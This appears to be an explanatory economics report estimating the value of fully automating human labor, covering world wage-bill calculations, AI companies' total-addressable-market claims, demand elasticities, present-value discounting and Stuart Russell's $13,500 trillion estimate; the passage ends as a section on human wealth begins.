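# Estimating the Economic Value of Fully Automating Human Labor

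## What an estimate of the gain from full automation measures

An estimate of the value of fully automating human labor is an attempt to quantify what the world would gain if machines could do all the work that people now do for pay. Economists make these estimates to study growth and wages, and founders and investors make them to judge how large a business in artificial intelligence (AI) could become. The results differ enormously, partly because people disagree about how an economy would respond to such machines. But much of the difference arises because some writers count the wages that machines would replace, while others count the extra goods that people could then consume.

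### Full automation and lesser kinds

Full automation means that machines can do every task people now do for pay, at a cost no higher than the human wage. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, used a similar definition. It counted an occupation as fully automatable once unaided machines could do it "better and more cheaply than human workers", and labor as a whole once that held for every occupation. Respondents were told to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Total wages include the pay for such work, so an estimate based on total wages will be somewhat too high if customers still insist on a person.

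The definition of full automation concerns what machines can do, so it can be met years before firms install them. It requires only that a machine cost no more than the worker it replaces. A machine that costs exactly as much meets the definition but saves the employer nothing. Any estimate of the gain therefore also needs an assumption about how far the machine's cost falls below the wage.

Many forecasts cover cognitive work only. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any cognitive work a human can. The paper separately assumes that robots will soon do all physical work too, though Korinek expects them to arrive later than AGI if AGI comes soon. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from an old observation in robotics that seeing, moving and handling things come easily to people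 but can take enormous amounts of computation, while mathematics takes relatively little. If the difference in computation is several orders of magnitude, as the paper assumes, people could go on doing essential physical tasks for a long time while the rest of the economy grew.

Present-day use of AI is narrower still. Most jobs consist of many tasks, and a machine that does one of them well does not replace the worker. Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022) gives the example of a radiologist, whose job includes reading mammograms and 26 other tasks, such as comforting worried patients. Brynjolfsson and two co-authors examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That finding predates today's language models and may no longer hold, but automating a task is still different from automating a job. Cost can also lead a firm to stop short of full automation.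 *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models the degree of automation as a choice that depends on how accurately a task must be done and how much labor a system of a given accuracy can replace.

Forecasts for the next few years mostly describe this partial automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models AI taking over a growing share of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. A difference between that figure and an estimate for full automation doesn't mean that one of them is wrong.

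### Five quantities in one small firm

Suppose a firm employs ten people at $50,000 a year each. A seller rents out machines that can each do one worker's job. Each machine costs $5,000 a year in resources to build and run, and rents for $20,000 a year. The firm replaces all ten workers, and its output stays the same. The workers find other jobs that pay $30,000 a year, where each adds $30,000 a year to the economy's output.

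| Quantity | Amount per year | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages replaced | $500,000 | Ten wages of $50,000 |
| Rise in output | $250,000 | $300,000 from the new jobs, less $50,000 of resources used up in the machines |
| Seller's revenue | $200,000 | Ten rentals at $20,000 |
| Private gain | $150,000 | Revenue less the $50,000 cost of the machines |
| Welfare | $50,000 | All gains and losses, with each dollar the workers lose counted twice |

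The social gain is the rise in what everyone together can consume, whoever receives it. Here it equals the rise in output, $250,000. That is the $300,000 gained by the firm and its customers plus the $150,000 gained by the seller, minus the $200,000 lost by the workers. In a whole economy, consumption would at first rise less than output because some of the extra output would go into building more machines. The private gain is the part of the social gain that the developers and owners of the technology keep as profit.

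Measuring welfare also requires judging how much a dollar matters to the person who gains or loses it. If every dollar counts the same, welfare rises by the full $250,000. If a dollar lost by a displaced worker counts double, the gain shrinks to $50,000, and if it counts two and a half times as much, the gain becomes a loss.

The private and social gains also change independently. If rival sellers push the rental price down to $5,000, the private gain disappears but the social gain is unchanged. If a lone seller charges $49,000, the private gain rises to $440,000, which is more than the social gain. The difference comes from the workers' lost pay. A developer's incentive to build the machines can therefore be larger or smaller than the benefit to everyone. Revenue is a poor measure of either gain, and the total addressable market that companies advertise is a worse one. Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy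 math* explains that figure as the revenue from winning every potential customer.

If the ten workers find no other job, the firm produces the same goods as before, but the economy has used $50,000 of resources on machines, so output falls by $50,000. The firm still saves $300,000, all of it at the workers' expense. The social gain therefore depends on what the workers do next. Under full automation, nobody will keep paying $30,000 for work that a machine does for $5,000, so the gain has to come mostly from adding machines. The old payroll of $500,000 would cover the cost of a hundred machines, which could do the work of a hundred people.

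Living standards can rise even if wages fall. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation would probably push wages down, perhaps below subsistence, but still leave most people vastly better off, because people also have income from other sources, such as investments. They founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, so they have a stake in the answer. Their argument also depends on how ownership is distributed. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarize work by Athey and Morton on countries that import AI from sellers with market power. Workers in such a country can lose their jobs and also pay high prices to a foreign monopolist, and the country can end up worse off even though the technology raises productivity.

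Output is an imperfect measure. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual statistic for it, misses free digital goods and many improvements in quality, which Agrawal and colleagues' volume covers at length. Any estimate built on existing work also leaves out goods that have not been invented yet. *The Turing Trap* imagines an inventor in Greece 3,500 years ago who automates every task that Greeks then did. The Greeks would have had plenty of what they already made, but none of the goods invented since.

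Few forecasts cover all of these quantities. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) tabulates predictions for growth, the labor share and consumer surplus, which is the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. The table lists a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast as predicting an extra 1.5 percent of growth a year, and marks both the labor share and consumer surplus as "not discussed".

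### Flows and stocks, levels and growth

Wages, output and profit are flows, measured in dollars per year. The price of a company is a stock, measured in dollars at one date. The seller's $150,000 a year is a flow, and an investor who expected it to last forever and discounted future income at 5 percent a year would pay $3 million for the business, because 5 percent of $3 million is $150,000. The two figures are both values of the same ten machines, so comparing the $3 million with one year of wages would make the machines look twenty times as valuable as they are.

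Readers can just as easily confuse a rise in the level of output with a rise in its growth rate. If an economy produces 100 this year and grows by 2 percent a year, a level effect of 50 percent raises output to 150 at once, and growth then continues at 2 percent. A growth effect leaves this year's output at 100 but raises the growth rate to, say, 4 percent.

| | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
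|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 122 | 149 | 269 |
| Level up by half, growth still 2% | 183 | 223 | 404 |
| Same starting level, growth 4% | 148 | 219 | 711 |

The level effect is ahead of the growth effect for about two decades and then falls far behind. The two can look alike in the data for years. If the 50 percent rise arrived gradually over a decade, measured growth would be about 6 percent a year for ten years and then return to 2 percent. An extra 1.5 points of growth that stops after ten years is also a level effect, of about 16 percent.

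### Three tools: labor share, production function, elasticity

The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to labor. If a country earns $100 and $55 of it pays for work, the labor share is 55 percent, and the other $45 goes to the owners of capital, land and firms. Self-employment makes the share harder to measure, because a shopkeeper's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the shop. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) counts employees' wages, benefits and employers' social contributions, plus an estimate of the part of self-employed income that pays for work.

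The labor share changes over time. In American nonfarm business it fell from 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), and then to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

A production function is a formula that relates quantities of inputs to the quantity of output. Korinek writes the function for an industrial economy as Y = A F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and equipment, L is labor and A is the state of technology. After full automation it becomes Y = A F(K, L + M), where M is machine labor, which adds to human labor one for one.

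In the common Cobb-Douglas form with a labor share of 55 percent, for example, output is Y = A K^0.45 L^0.55. If an economy adds as many machine workers as it has human ones, and the people keep working, labor doubles. Output rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or only 46 percent, because twice as many workers share the same buildings and equipment. If capital doubles as well, output doubles.

Korinek expects a growth effect because more of both K and M can be built, whereas the number of people cannot be increased at will, so no fixed input remains to hold output back. But Agrawal and colleagues report an analysis by Ben Jones in which physical experiments, regulatory approval and the pace of human adoption continue to limit innovation, however much machine intelligence is available.

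The elasticity of substitution measures how easily producers can replace one input or task with another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, making one input 10 percent cheaper relative to the other raises its relative use by only about 5 percent.

Suppose that output depends equally on desk work and physical work, and that machines multiply the desk work by ten while the physical work stays as it was. With D for desk work, P for physical work and σ for the elasticity, the standard formula is Y = (½D^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. At an elasticity of 0.5, output rises to 1.8 times its old level, and even unlimited desk work would no more than double it. An elasticity of 2 gives 4.3 times. (At exactly 1 the formula turns into Cobb-Douglas, and the answer is 3.2.)

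Estimates for cognitive labor depend heavily on this parameter. The research group Epoch AI published an analysis of automating only the work that people can do remotely. The economy doubles in the most conservative scenario and grows more than tenfold in an optimistic one, which the author considers more likely. Under full automation, machines could also do the physical work, so it would no longer be a bottleneck.

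### The running example

A single set of round numbers makes the methods easier to compare. World output is $110 trillion a year and the labor share is 55 percent, so the wage bill is about $60 trillion. The wage bill is all labor compensation paid in a year, including an estimate for the self-employed. Output grows by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate, which is used to convert future gains to present value, is 5 percent.

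The output figure is a little out of date. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output at $111.6 trillion in 2024 and $118.2 trillion in 2025. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) gives the fund's October forecast for 2026 as above $128 trillion. The labor share is slightly high, since the world figure has lately been a little over 52 percent. The two errors partly cancel, and with current numbers the wage bill would be about $67 trillion. Fortune reported that Mechanize also gave a total of $60 trillion on its website.

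Two percent is close to the growth of output per person. The United Nations' *Decent work and economic growth* puts that growth at 2.0 percent for 2023 and 1.9 percent for 2024. Total output grows faster, by 2.4 to 2.9 percent a year in the IMF's recent figures and projections at market exchange rates. The 5 percent discount rate is an assumption.

The estimate also depends on the exchange rates used. The $110 trillion figure converts each country's output into dollars at market rates. Adjusted for the fact that a dollar buys more in poor countries, the IMF's total for 2024 is $198 trillion, and the same labor share would give a wage bill of $109 trillion. Market rates suit estimates of sellers' revenue, because sellers collect money at those rates. The adjusted figure is arguably better for estimating what people can consume.

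This report starts by adding up the world's wages, the simplest method, because the other methods all correct it in some way. It then converts the yearly gain into a present value, which depends heavily on the discount rate. Summing gains task by task replaces the single wage total with detail about which work machines can do and how much they save. Growth models go furthest because they allow machine labor to accumulate and wages, prices and interest rates to respond. How the gain is divided between workers, owners and consumers depends on those responses, and investment and asset prices provide a partial check from outside the models. The report then builds on this analysis to examine how a gain of this size affects a race between developers, and how much delay and safety spending it could justify.

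## The world's wage bill as a measure of the market

The simplest method multiplies world output by the labor share and treats the result, about $60 trillion a year in the running example, as the size of the market. The reasoning is that employers already pay that much for work, so a company whose machines could do all of that work could collect the same amount.

Statistical agencies publish both numbers, and multiplying them is valid. But the result measures the market only if customers would pay as much for a machine's work as they now pay for a person's, and would buy the same amount of it. Neither is likely if machines are much cheaper than people. Companies still quote totals of this size, and the published figures don't all count the same thing.

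### The figures that companies have put forward

Mechanize used the simplest form of this method. In their April announcement of the company, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) called the market potential "absurdly large" and put workers' total pay at around $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide. They gave no source or calculation for these figures.

Both numbers are plausible. The world total matches the running example. For the United States, a GDP of $32.5 trillion and the 52.8 percent labor share of nonfarm business would give $17.2 trillion. The match is rough because that labor share leaves out government and the GDP figure is from 2026. However, the world total covers much more work than Mechanize's product was meant for. The company planned to sell simulated workplaces, tests and data for training AI on skills such as using a computer and coordinating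 with others, while the $60 trillion also includes wages for harvesting crops and bathing hospital patients. Barnett and his co-founders wrote that most of the value could not be captured with the AI models of the time because of failings such as unreliability.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, reportedly took a similar approach before its initial public offering. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company was preparing to tell investors its market exceeds $30 trillion. According to the Journal, Anthropic started from all the work that AI models could do rather than from an existing category such as business software. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, told Nolan that if Claude does a person's work from start to finish, its market is "essentially the labor market for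 that work output".

The $30 trillion figure is half the wage bill in the running example. Nolan doesn't break it down by occupation or country, so it is hard to tell which wages it includes. The figure comes from press reports published two months before Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. The filing's cover pages give no market size.

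SpaceX's similar figure probably has nothing to do with wages. The company acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026 and filed for an IPO in May, claiming a total addressable market of $28.5 trillion. AI accounts for 93 percent of that, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*, lists the parts of the total and notes that the estimates exclude China and Russia. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, tried to work out how SpaceX estimated each part.

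| Part of the market | SpaceX's figure | Likely construction, according to capefearadvisors |
|---|---|---|
| Space | $370 billion | A research firm's estimate of the space economy |
| Starlink broadband | $870 billion | 1.75 billion households at $42 a month |
| Starlink mobile | $740 billion | 6.5 billion devices at $9.50 a month |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | About 127 million AI chips at $3.33 an hour, with adjustments |
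| AI consumer subscriptions | $760 billion | 5.5 billion people at nearly $12 a month |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion | Worldwide spending in 2025 |
| Enterprise applications | $22.7 trillion | A measure of the world's digital economy |

The last line makes up four fifths of the total. capefearadvisors traces it to a report by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. The report's measure covers all economic activity that relies on digital technologies or is enabled or significantly enhanced by them, including online shopping, telecommunications and digital banking. By comparison, industry forecasts for business software in 2030 range from $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion.

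The newsletter did this tracing itself, but SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is consistent with it. The 41 sources that SpaceX lists for its market data include the digital economy report and the World Bank's GDP figures, but no wage statistics. However, the $22.7 trillion covers the whole world, while SpaceX told investors that its global estimates exclude China and Russia. Either SpaceX did not apply the exclusion to this figure, or the figure has another origin.

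The sum also counts some sales that SpaceX could not make together. SpaceX cannot rent out a chip that is running its own business software, yet the sum includes both the software and the rental.

Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, finds Anthropic's figure larger than SpaceX's. That comparison means little if one total counts work and the other mostly counts sales of ordinary goods and services.

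Critics have attacked both figures. The economist Ryan Cummings told Axios that SpaceX's was "farcical". Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, calls the total addressable market a "gaming tool" of founders, venture capitalists and bankers. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), he dismisses a $22 trillion market for AI as fiction. The analyst Fred Hickey, whom Nolan quotes, objects that Anthropic's $30 trillion is nearly as large as the American economy. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the market is worldwide and the world's wages are about twice that amount. Actual sales are a more useful comparison. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year at the end of July 2026, or about 0.2 percent of $30 trillion. Its reported target for the end of the decade, close to $200 billion, is less than 1 percent.

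Companies made claims like these before the AI boom. According to Axios, Uber's 2019 prospectus put its market at $5.7 trillion, a figure that would cover essentially every trip in 175 countries, including those on public transit. Existing spending can also underestimate a company's potential market. Amazon's 1997 prospectus described only the world book market, then worth $90 billion a year, but the company later expanded far beyond books.

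### Why world totals run from $50 trillion to $60 trillion

Estimates of the total wage bill differ partly because they treat the self-employed differently. Suppose a country produces $100 of output. Employees earn $40 of it, farmers, shopkeepers and other self-employed people earn $20, and companies and landlords earn the remaining $40. If statisticians count only employees' pay, the labor share is 40 percent. If they also count everything the self-employed earn, it is 60 percent. A compromise is to divide self-employed income between labor and capital in the same proportion as the rest of the economy's income. Employees earn $40 of the other $80, so half of the $20 counts as labor income and the labor share is 50 percent.

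Another method credits each self-employed person with the average employee's wage, but this works badly in poor countries. If half of the workers in the example were self-employed, this method would assign them $40, twice what they earn from all sources. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that compiles the world figures, instead estimates self-employed people's pay from the pay of employees with similar characteristics. It most recently put the world's labor share at a little over 52 percent.

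The other main choices are the year and the exchange rate. The table multiplies several figures for world output by three labor shares. The lowest share, 45 percent, represents a method that counts little of the self-employed's income as labor income.

| World output | Share of 45% | Share of 52% | Share of 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion (roughly 2022) | $45 trillion | $52 trillion | $55 trillion |
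| $111.6 trillion (2024) | $50 trillion | $58 trillion | $61 trillion |
| $118.2 trillion (2025) | $53 trillion | $61 trillion | $65 trillion |
| $128 trillion (2026 forecast) | $58 trillion | $67 trillion | $70 trillion |
| $198 trillion (2024, adjusted for purchasing power) | $89 trillion | $103 trillion | $109 trillion |

The 2024 row spans almost exactly $50 trillion to $60 trillion. Applying the ILO's share to an output figure that is a few years old can also give an estimate near the bottom of that range.

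Adjusting for purchasing power changes the total far more than anything else in the table, but wages at market exchange rates determine which workers a machine can profitably replace. A clerk in a poor country might earn $4,000 a year at market rates, which buys as much there as $10,000 would in the United States. The clerk's employer would pay at most $4,000 a year for a machine that did the same job, and would keep the clerk if the machine cost $5,000 a year to run. Because chips cost about the same everywhere, low-paid work is the last part of the wage bill that machines could profitably take over, even where they can already do it.

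An estimate of the market's size also needs to specify a year, and capefearadvisors points out that SpaceX gave none. If wages grow with output at 2 percent a year, a wage bill of $60 trillion grows to $73 trillion after ten years and $89 trillion after twenty. A company that expects full automation in the 2040s would understate the wages it could replace if it used today's wage bill.

### Counting only cognitive or remote work

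Software without a body can do only part of the world's paid work, and the size of that part depends on how one classifies the work. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, sorted American occupations by whether people could do them entirely from home. About 37 percent of jobs met this criterion, and they accounted for 46 percent of wages because they pay more than average.

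Applied to Mechanize's $18 trillion for the United States, 46 percent comes to $8.3 trillion. Dingel and Neiman found that poorer countries have a smaller share of such jobs. How much smaller their share of world wages is takes a guess:

| Remote share of wages outside the United States | Remote wages, world total |
|---|---|
| 20% | $17 trillion |
| 30% | $21 trillion |
| 46%, as in the United States | $28 trillion |

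The figure in the middle row, which seems the most reasonable, is about a third of the full $60 trillion. Anthropic's reported figure is higher than those in all three rows. It would match a newer wage bill of $67 trillion if the whole world had the American mix of jobs, since 46 percent of $67 trillion is $31 trillion.

The estimate could also come from counting tasks instead of jobs. A nurse cannot work from home, but a language model could do much of a nurse's record-keeping. Counting such tasks raises the total, while leaving out the parts of remote jobs that customers want a person to do lowers it. Payroll data don't help much, because they record what a nurse earns and not how much of it pays for record-keeping. Dividing the salary by the hours spent on each task treats an hour of paperwork as worth as much as an hour of emergency care.

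The wages at stake are also a poor guide to how much automation would raise output. Remote work accounts for perhaps a third of the wage bill, yet even in Epoch AI's most conservative scenario, automating it would double the size of the economy, adding $110 trillion a year. That is about five times the remote wages in the middle row. The wage bill cannot account for a gain of that size because it measures today's amount of work at today's wages.

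### Revenue when machine labor costs a tenth of the wage

Suppose that machines can do all work for a tenth of the human wage, and that competition between sellers pushes the price down to that cost. If buyers wanted exactly as much work as before, they would spend $6 trillion on it instead of $60 trillion. They would probably want more, and how much more depends on the elasticity of demand. This is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. (It is a different quantity from the elasticity of substitution, though the two are related.)

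If the elasticity is the same at every price, the calculation is short. Let p be the new price as a fraction of the old wage and ε the elasticity. The amount of work that people buy is p^(−ε) times the old amount, and they spend $60 trillion × p^(1−ε) on it. With p at 0.1:

| Elasticity of demand | Work bought, compared with today | Sellers' revenue | Buyers' gain | Social gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
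| 0.5 | 3.2 times | $19 trillion | $82 trillion | $22 trillion |
| 1 | 10 times | $60 trillion | $138 trillion | $78 trillion |
| 2 | 100 times | $600 trillion | $540 trillion | $480 trillion |

Buyers save $54 trillion on the work they were already buying, and they also gain from extra work that is worth more to them than its price. Their total gain, summed over each step as the price p falls from 1 to 0.1, is $60 trillion times the integral of p^(−ε) over that range. If the elasticity ε is 1, the integral is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, and the total gain is $138 trillion.

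The social gain is net of the $60 trillion that people no longer earn. This makes the harsh assumption that these people produce nothing else, but what happens to wages is covered in a later section. Sellers make no profit in any row because they charge only what the machines cost.

The wage bill overstates sellers' revenue by a factor of three at an elasticity of 0.5 and understates it by a factor of ten at an elasticity of 2. The two are equal only at an elasticity of 1, where the social gain is still 30 percent larger than the wage bill. If demand did not respond to price at all, society would lose $6 trillion, just as output fell in the small firm's case when the ten workers found no other job.

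Different kinds of work surely have different elasticities. A company needs to run its payroll only once a month however cheap that becomes, but many people who never hire a lawyer or a private tutor would hire one at a tenth of the price.

An elasticity of 2 is possible for the economy as a whole, even though the $600 trillion in spending it implies is more than five times what the world produces today. The extra work would produce extra output, so income would rise too. In the Cobb-Douglas function from the previous section, if buildings and equipment stay fixed and capital's share of income is 45 percent, the elasticity of demand for labor is 1/0.45, or about 2.2. A tenfold fall in the price of labor would then lead firms to use about 170 times as much of it, and output would rise about seventeenfold.

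That result is not very reliable because it has 170 workers sharing the equipment that one person uses now, far outside the conditions economists had in mind when they fitted such functions to data. If labor and equipment replace each other less easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the elasticity of demand for labor starts at about 1.1 and falls as firms add labor. The lower two rows of the table are therefore possible for the whole economy only if output grows enormously, and a demand curve alone cannot show whether it would.

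All of these revenue figures assume competition. A monopolist would charge more. At an elasticity of 0.5 or 1, cutting the price never raises revenue, and the monopolist has to run more machines to meet the extra demand, so the best price is just below the human wage. That price brings in close to $60 trillion of revenue and close to $54 trillion of profit. Someone who calls the wage bill a company's market is in effect assuming a monopolist who charges the full wage. At an elasticity of 2, even a monopolist would make more profit by cutting the price to a fifth of the wage, which would bring in $300 trillion of revenue and $150 trillion of profit.

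Prices so far suggest competition, at least for computing power. The hourly rent of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, fell from about $8 in early 2023 to $3.33 in late 2025, according to figures the newsletter capefearadvisors takes from one of SpaceX's own sources. SpaceX's estimate for AI infrastructure appears to apply the 2025 price to the number of chips expected in 2030. If the rent fell to $1.75 by then, as the newsletter projects, the estimate would be little more than half as large. Brunicki also told Nolan that specialized models built on cheap open-source systems could make it hard for Anthropic to capture a large share of its market.

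Damodaran expects the cost of basic AI products to keep falling, but he expects products that replace highly paid labor to be harder to make cheaper and companies that keep their models closed to have more power over prices. If he is right, the wages of lawyers and engineers are a better guide to future revenue than the wages of routine office workers.

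## Turning yearly gains into a present value

The amounts in the previous section are all yearly. Full automation would presumably last, so its value today depends on the gains in every later year as well as the first. Its present value is the sum of these gains, with each future gain reduced using the discount rate.

The $60 trillion wage bill is a convenient stand-in for the yearly gain. However, when machines cost a tenth of the wage, the social gain ranged from $22 trillion to $480 trillion, depending on demand. Present value is proportional to the yearly gain, so a reader who prefers the $22 trillion figure can multiply each result for the wage bill by 22/60.

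### The formula

Suppose that the first gain, G, arrives a year from now, and that the gain then grows at a rate g. With a discount rate r, the present value is

V = G/(1 + r) + G(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + G(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

In the running example the terms are $57.1 trillion, $55.5 trillion, $53.9 trillion and so on, each about 3 percent smaller than the one before. A shortcut gives the total. Imagine someone who owns the whole stream. After a year the owner has received G and still holds a stream just like the original, except that every payment is larger by g, so it is worth V(1 + g). At a discount rate of r, having V today is as good as having V(1 + r) in a year. So V(1 + r) = G + V(1 + g), which simplifies to

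V = G/(r − g)

The growth rate and the discount rate must either both include inflation or both exclude it. The 2 percent growth rate in the running example excludes inflation, so the 5 percent discount rate must too.

The table gives the present value of $60 trillion a year, in trillions of dollars.

| Discount rate | No growth | 1% growth | 2% growth | 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | No finite value |
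| 4% | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 5% | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 7% | 857 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| 10% | 600 | 667 | 750 | 857 |

The present value depends on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, so when the gap is small, a slight change in either rate has a large effect. With 2 percent growth, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 3 percent triples the value, from $2,000 trillion to $6,000 trillion. Raising it from 5 to 10 percent cuts the value to $750 trillion. Whether the world's wages are $50 trillion or $60 trillion matters much less.

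A low discount rate also makes the present value depend more on the distant future. At 10 percent, half of the total comes from about the first nine years. At 5 percent, half of the $2,000 trillion comes from the first 24 years. At 3 percent, it takes 71 years to reach half of the $6,000 trillion, and 38 percent of the total comes from gains more than a century away, which nobody can forecast.

Someone unsure of the discount rate should average the present values, not the rates. If 3 percent and 10 percent seem equally likely, the average value is $3,375 trillion. Using the average rate, 6.5 percent, would give only $1,333 trillion.

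### Late and gradual arrival

The formula assumes that machines take over all work at once and that the first full year of gains starts today. If full automation is T years away, the value shrinks to

V = G/(r − g) × ((1 + g)/(1 + r))^T

A ten-year wait reduces the $2,000 trillion to about $1,500 trillion, a loss of a quarter. The factor (1 + g)^T accounts for growth in the wage bill during the wait. Leaving it out would give $1,230 trillion, which is too low if the gain grows with the economy. The formula applies to delay for any reason, but postponing automation on purpose to make it safer also has benefits, which a later section weighs against this loss.

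Gradual adoption is a series of delays. If firms automate a tenth of all work each year for ten years, one tenth of the gain starts at once, another tenth starts a year late, and the last tenth starts nine years late. The average delay is four and a half years, and the value falls by about 12 percent. These are the results for 2 percent growth, in trillions of dollars:

| Discount rate | All at once, now | 10-year wait | 20-year wait | Spread over 10 years | Spread over 20 years |
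|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6,000 | 5,440 | 4,940 | 5,740 | 5,480 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,120 | 1,760 | 1,540 |
| 10% | 750 | 350 | 170 | 550 | 400 |

Waiting and gradual adoption together reduce the present value more than either does alone. A ten-year wait followed by twenty years of adoption would leave about $1,150 trillion at a discount rate of 5 percent. At 10 percent, a twenty-year wait alone removes more than three quarters of the value. Timing therefore matters far more to investors who require 10 percent returns than to a government that discounts at 3 percent.

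### Stuart Russell's $13,500 trillion

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell reached a much larger figure without using wages. He estimated the value of giving everyone on Earth a living standard that a rich country would consider respectable. He chose the 88th percentile in the United States, which was $100,000 a year in 2016, and admitted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. World output per person that year was $10,133, so output would have to rise by a factor of 9.87, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion, an increase of $674 trillion a year. Dividing that increase by 5 percent gives $13,480 trillion, which Russell rounds to $13,500 trillion and calls a "ballpark figure" for what human-level AI might be worth.

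Russell's arithmetic is correct. His result is almost seven times the $2,000 trillion in the running example because his yearly gain is eleven times as large. The ratio is less than eleven because he assumes the gain doesn't grow. With 2 percent growth, the same gain would be worth about $22,500 trillion.

The target is more generous than it sounds because output per person counts children too, so a family of four would account for $400,000 of output a year. The starting figure of $76 trillion is at market exchange rates. With the IMF's purchasing power adjustment for 2024, output would need to rise only about five and a half times. But this lowers the yearly gain only to about $615 trillion, because most of the $750 trillion would still be new output.

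Russell also compares the $750 trillion with an output that stays at $76 trillion forever. Yet he notes elsewhere in the chapter that output per person rose tenfold between 1820 and 2010 without AI, or about 1.2 percent a year. If output would have grown by 2 percent a year anyway, the world would reach $750 trillion in about 116 years, and AI would only get it there sooner. Subtracting that growth lowers the value by less than a tenth, to about $12,500 trillion, because at a 5 percent discount rate the distant years in which growth would have closed the gap add very little to the present value.

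The weak point is the tenfold rise. Russell himself calls these "made-up numbers" unless one has some idea how AI could raise production that much. He suggests that machines multiply what each person can produce. If ten people can manage a thousand self-driving taxis, each person provides a hundred times as much transportation as a driver does now, and the same could hold for building the cars and mining the metal. This reasonably explains why labor would stop being scarce, but it doesn't show that output would rise tenfold, because the extra taxis also have to be built. In the Cobb-Douglas function from the first section, output rises tenfold if labor and capital both do. If capital stays fixed, a tenfold rise in output requires 66 times as much labor.

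Russell did not subtract the cost of that capital. Suppose each dollar of yearly output needs three dollars of buildings and equipment, and 5 percent of that capital wears out each year. Producing another $674 trillion a year would then take about $2,000 trillion of new capital. Replacing what wears out would cost about $100 trillion a year, which has a present value of another $2,000 trillion. Together these costs would reduce the $13,500 trillion by about 30 percent. The reduction would be larger if robots wear out faster than buildings do.

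In a note, Russell puts the value at $9,400 trillion if the growth takes ten years and $6,800 trillion if it takes twenty. He doesn't show the calculation, but both figures follow if output grows at a steady 26 percent a year for ten years, or 12 percent for twenty, then stops at $750 trillion, and each year's gain counts for 95 percent as much as the previous year's. Both estimates assume that growth starts now. If nothing happened for ten years and the whole gain then arrived at once, the value would fall from $13,500 trillion to about $8,300 trillion.

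The figure is also a gain to society as a whole. Russell uses it to explain why companies and countries invest tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, sums he calls minuscule by comparison. But a company can expect only the part it keeps as profit. Suppose all developers together kept 1 percent of the extra output, or $6.7 trillion a year. Discounted at 5 percent, that income would be worth $135 trillion. Investors in a risky technology might require a 15 percent return, which would lower the value to $45 trillion, and a ten-year wait at that rate would lower it to $11 trillion. That is still an enormous sum, but it is less than a thousandth of Russell's figure.

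Russell's lecture slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, repeat the estimate as $13.5 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). In late 2025, Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, a summary of a podcast interview, quoted Russell on a larger prize of $15 quadrillion, which acts as a "quadrillion dollar magnet" on AI companies. The summary doesn't explain how he got the new figure. Capitalizing $750 trillion at 5 percent produces exactly $15 quadrillion, but that would count the world's existing output as a gain from AI. Russell may have rounded up, or allowed for some growth in the world economy since 2016. He can't have updated the calculation fully, since a tenfold rise from the 2024 output of $111.6 trillion would be worth about $20 quadrillion.

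The statistician I. J. Good, who popularized the idea of an intelligence explosion, gave a far larger figure. According to a note in *Human Compatible*, he valued human-level AI at one "megaKeynes" or more, meaning a million times the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes's contributions. A 1963 estimate had put those at £100 billion, which makes a megaKeynes worth about $2,200,000 trillion in 2016 dollars. Good was thinking mainly of the chance that AI would ensure humanity's survival, and he later wondered whether the figure should have been negative.

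### What people's future earnings are worth now

Economists have long estimated human wealth, the present value of what people will earn. Their estimates provide a check on the $2,000 trillion figure.

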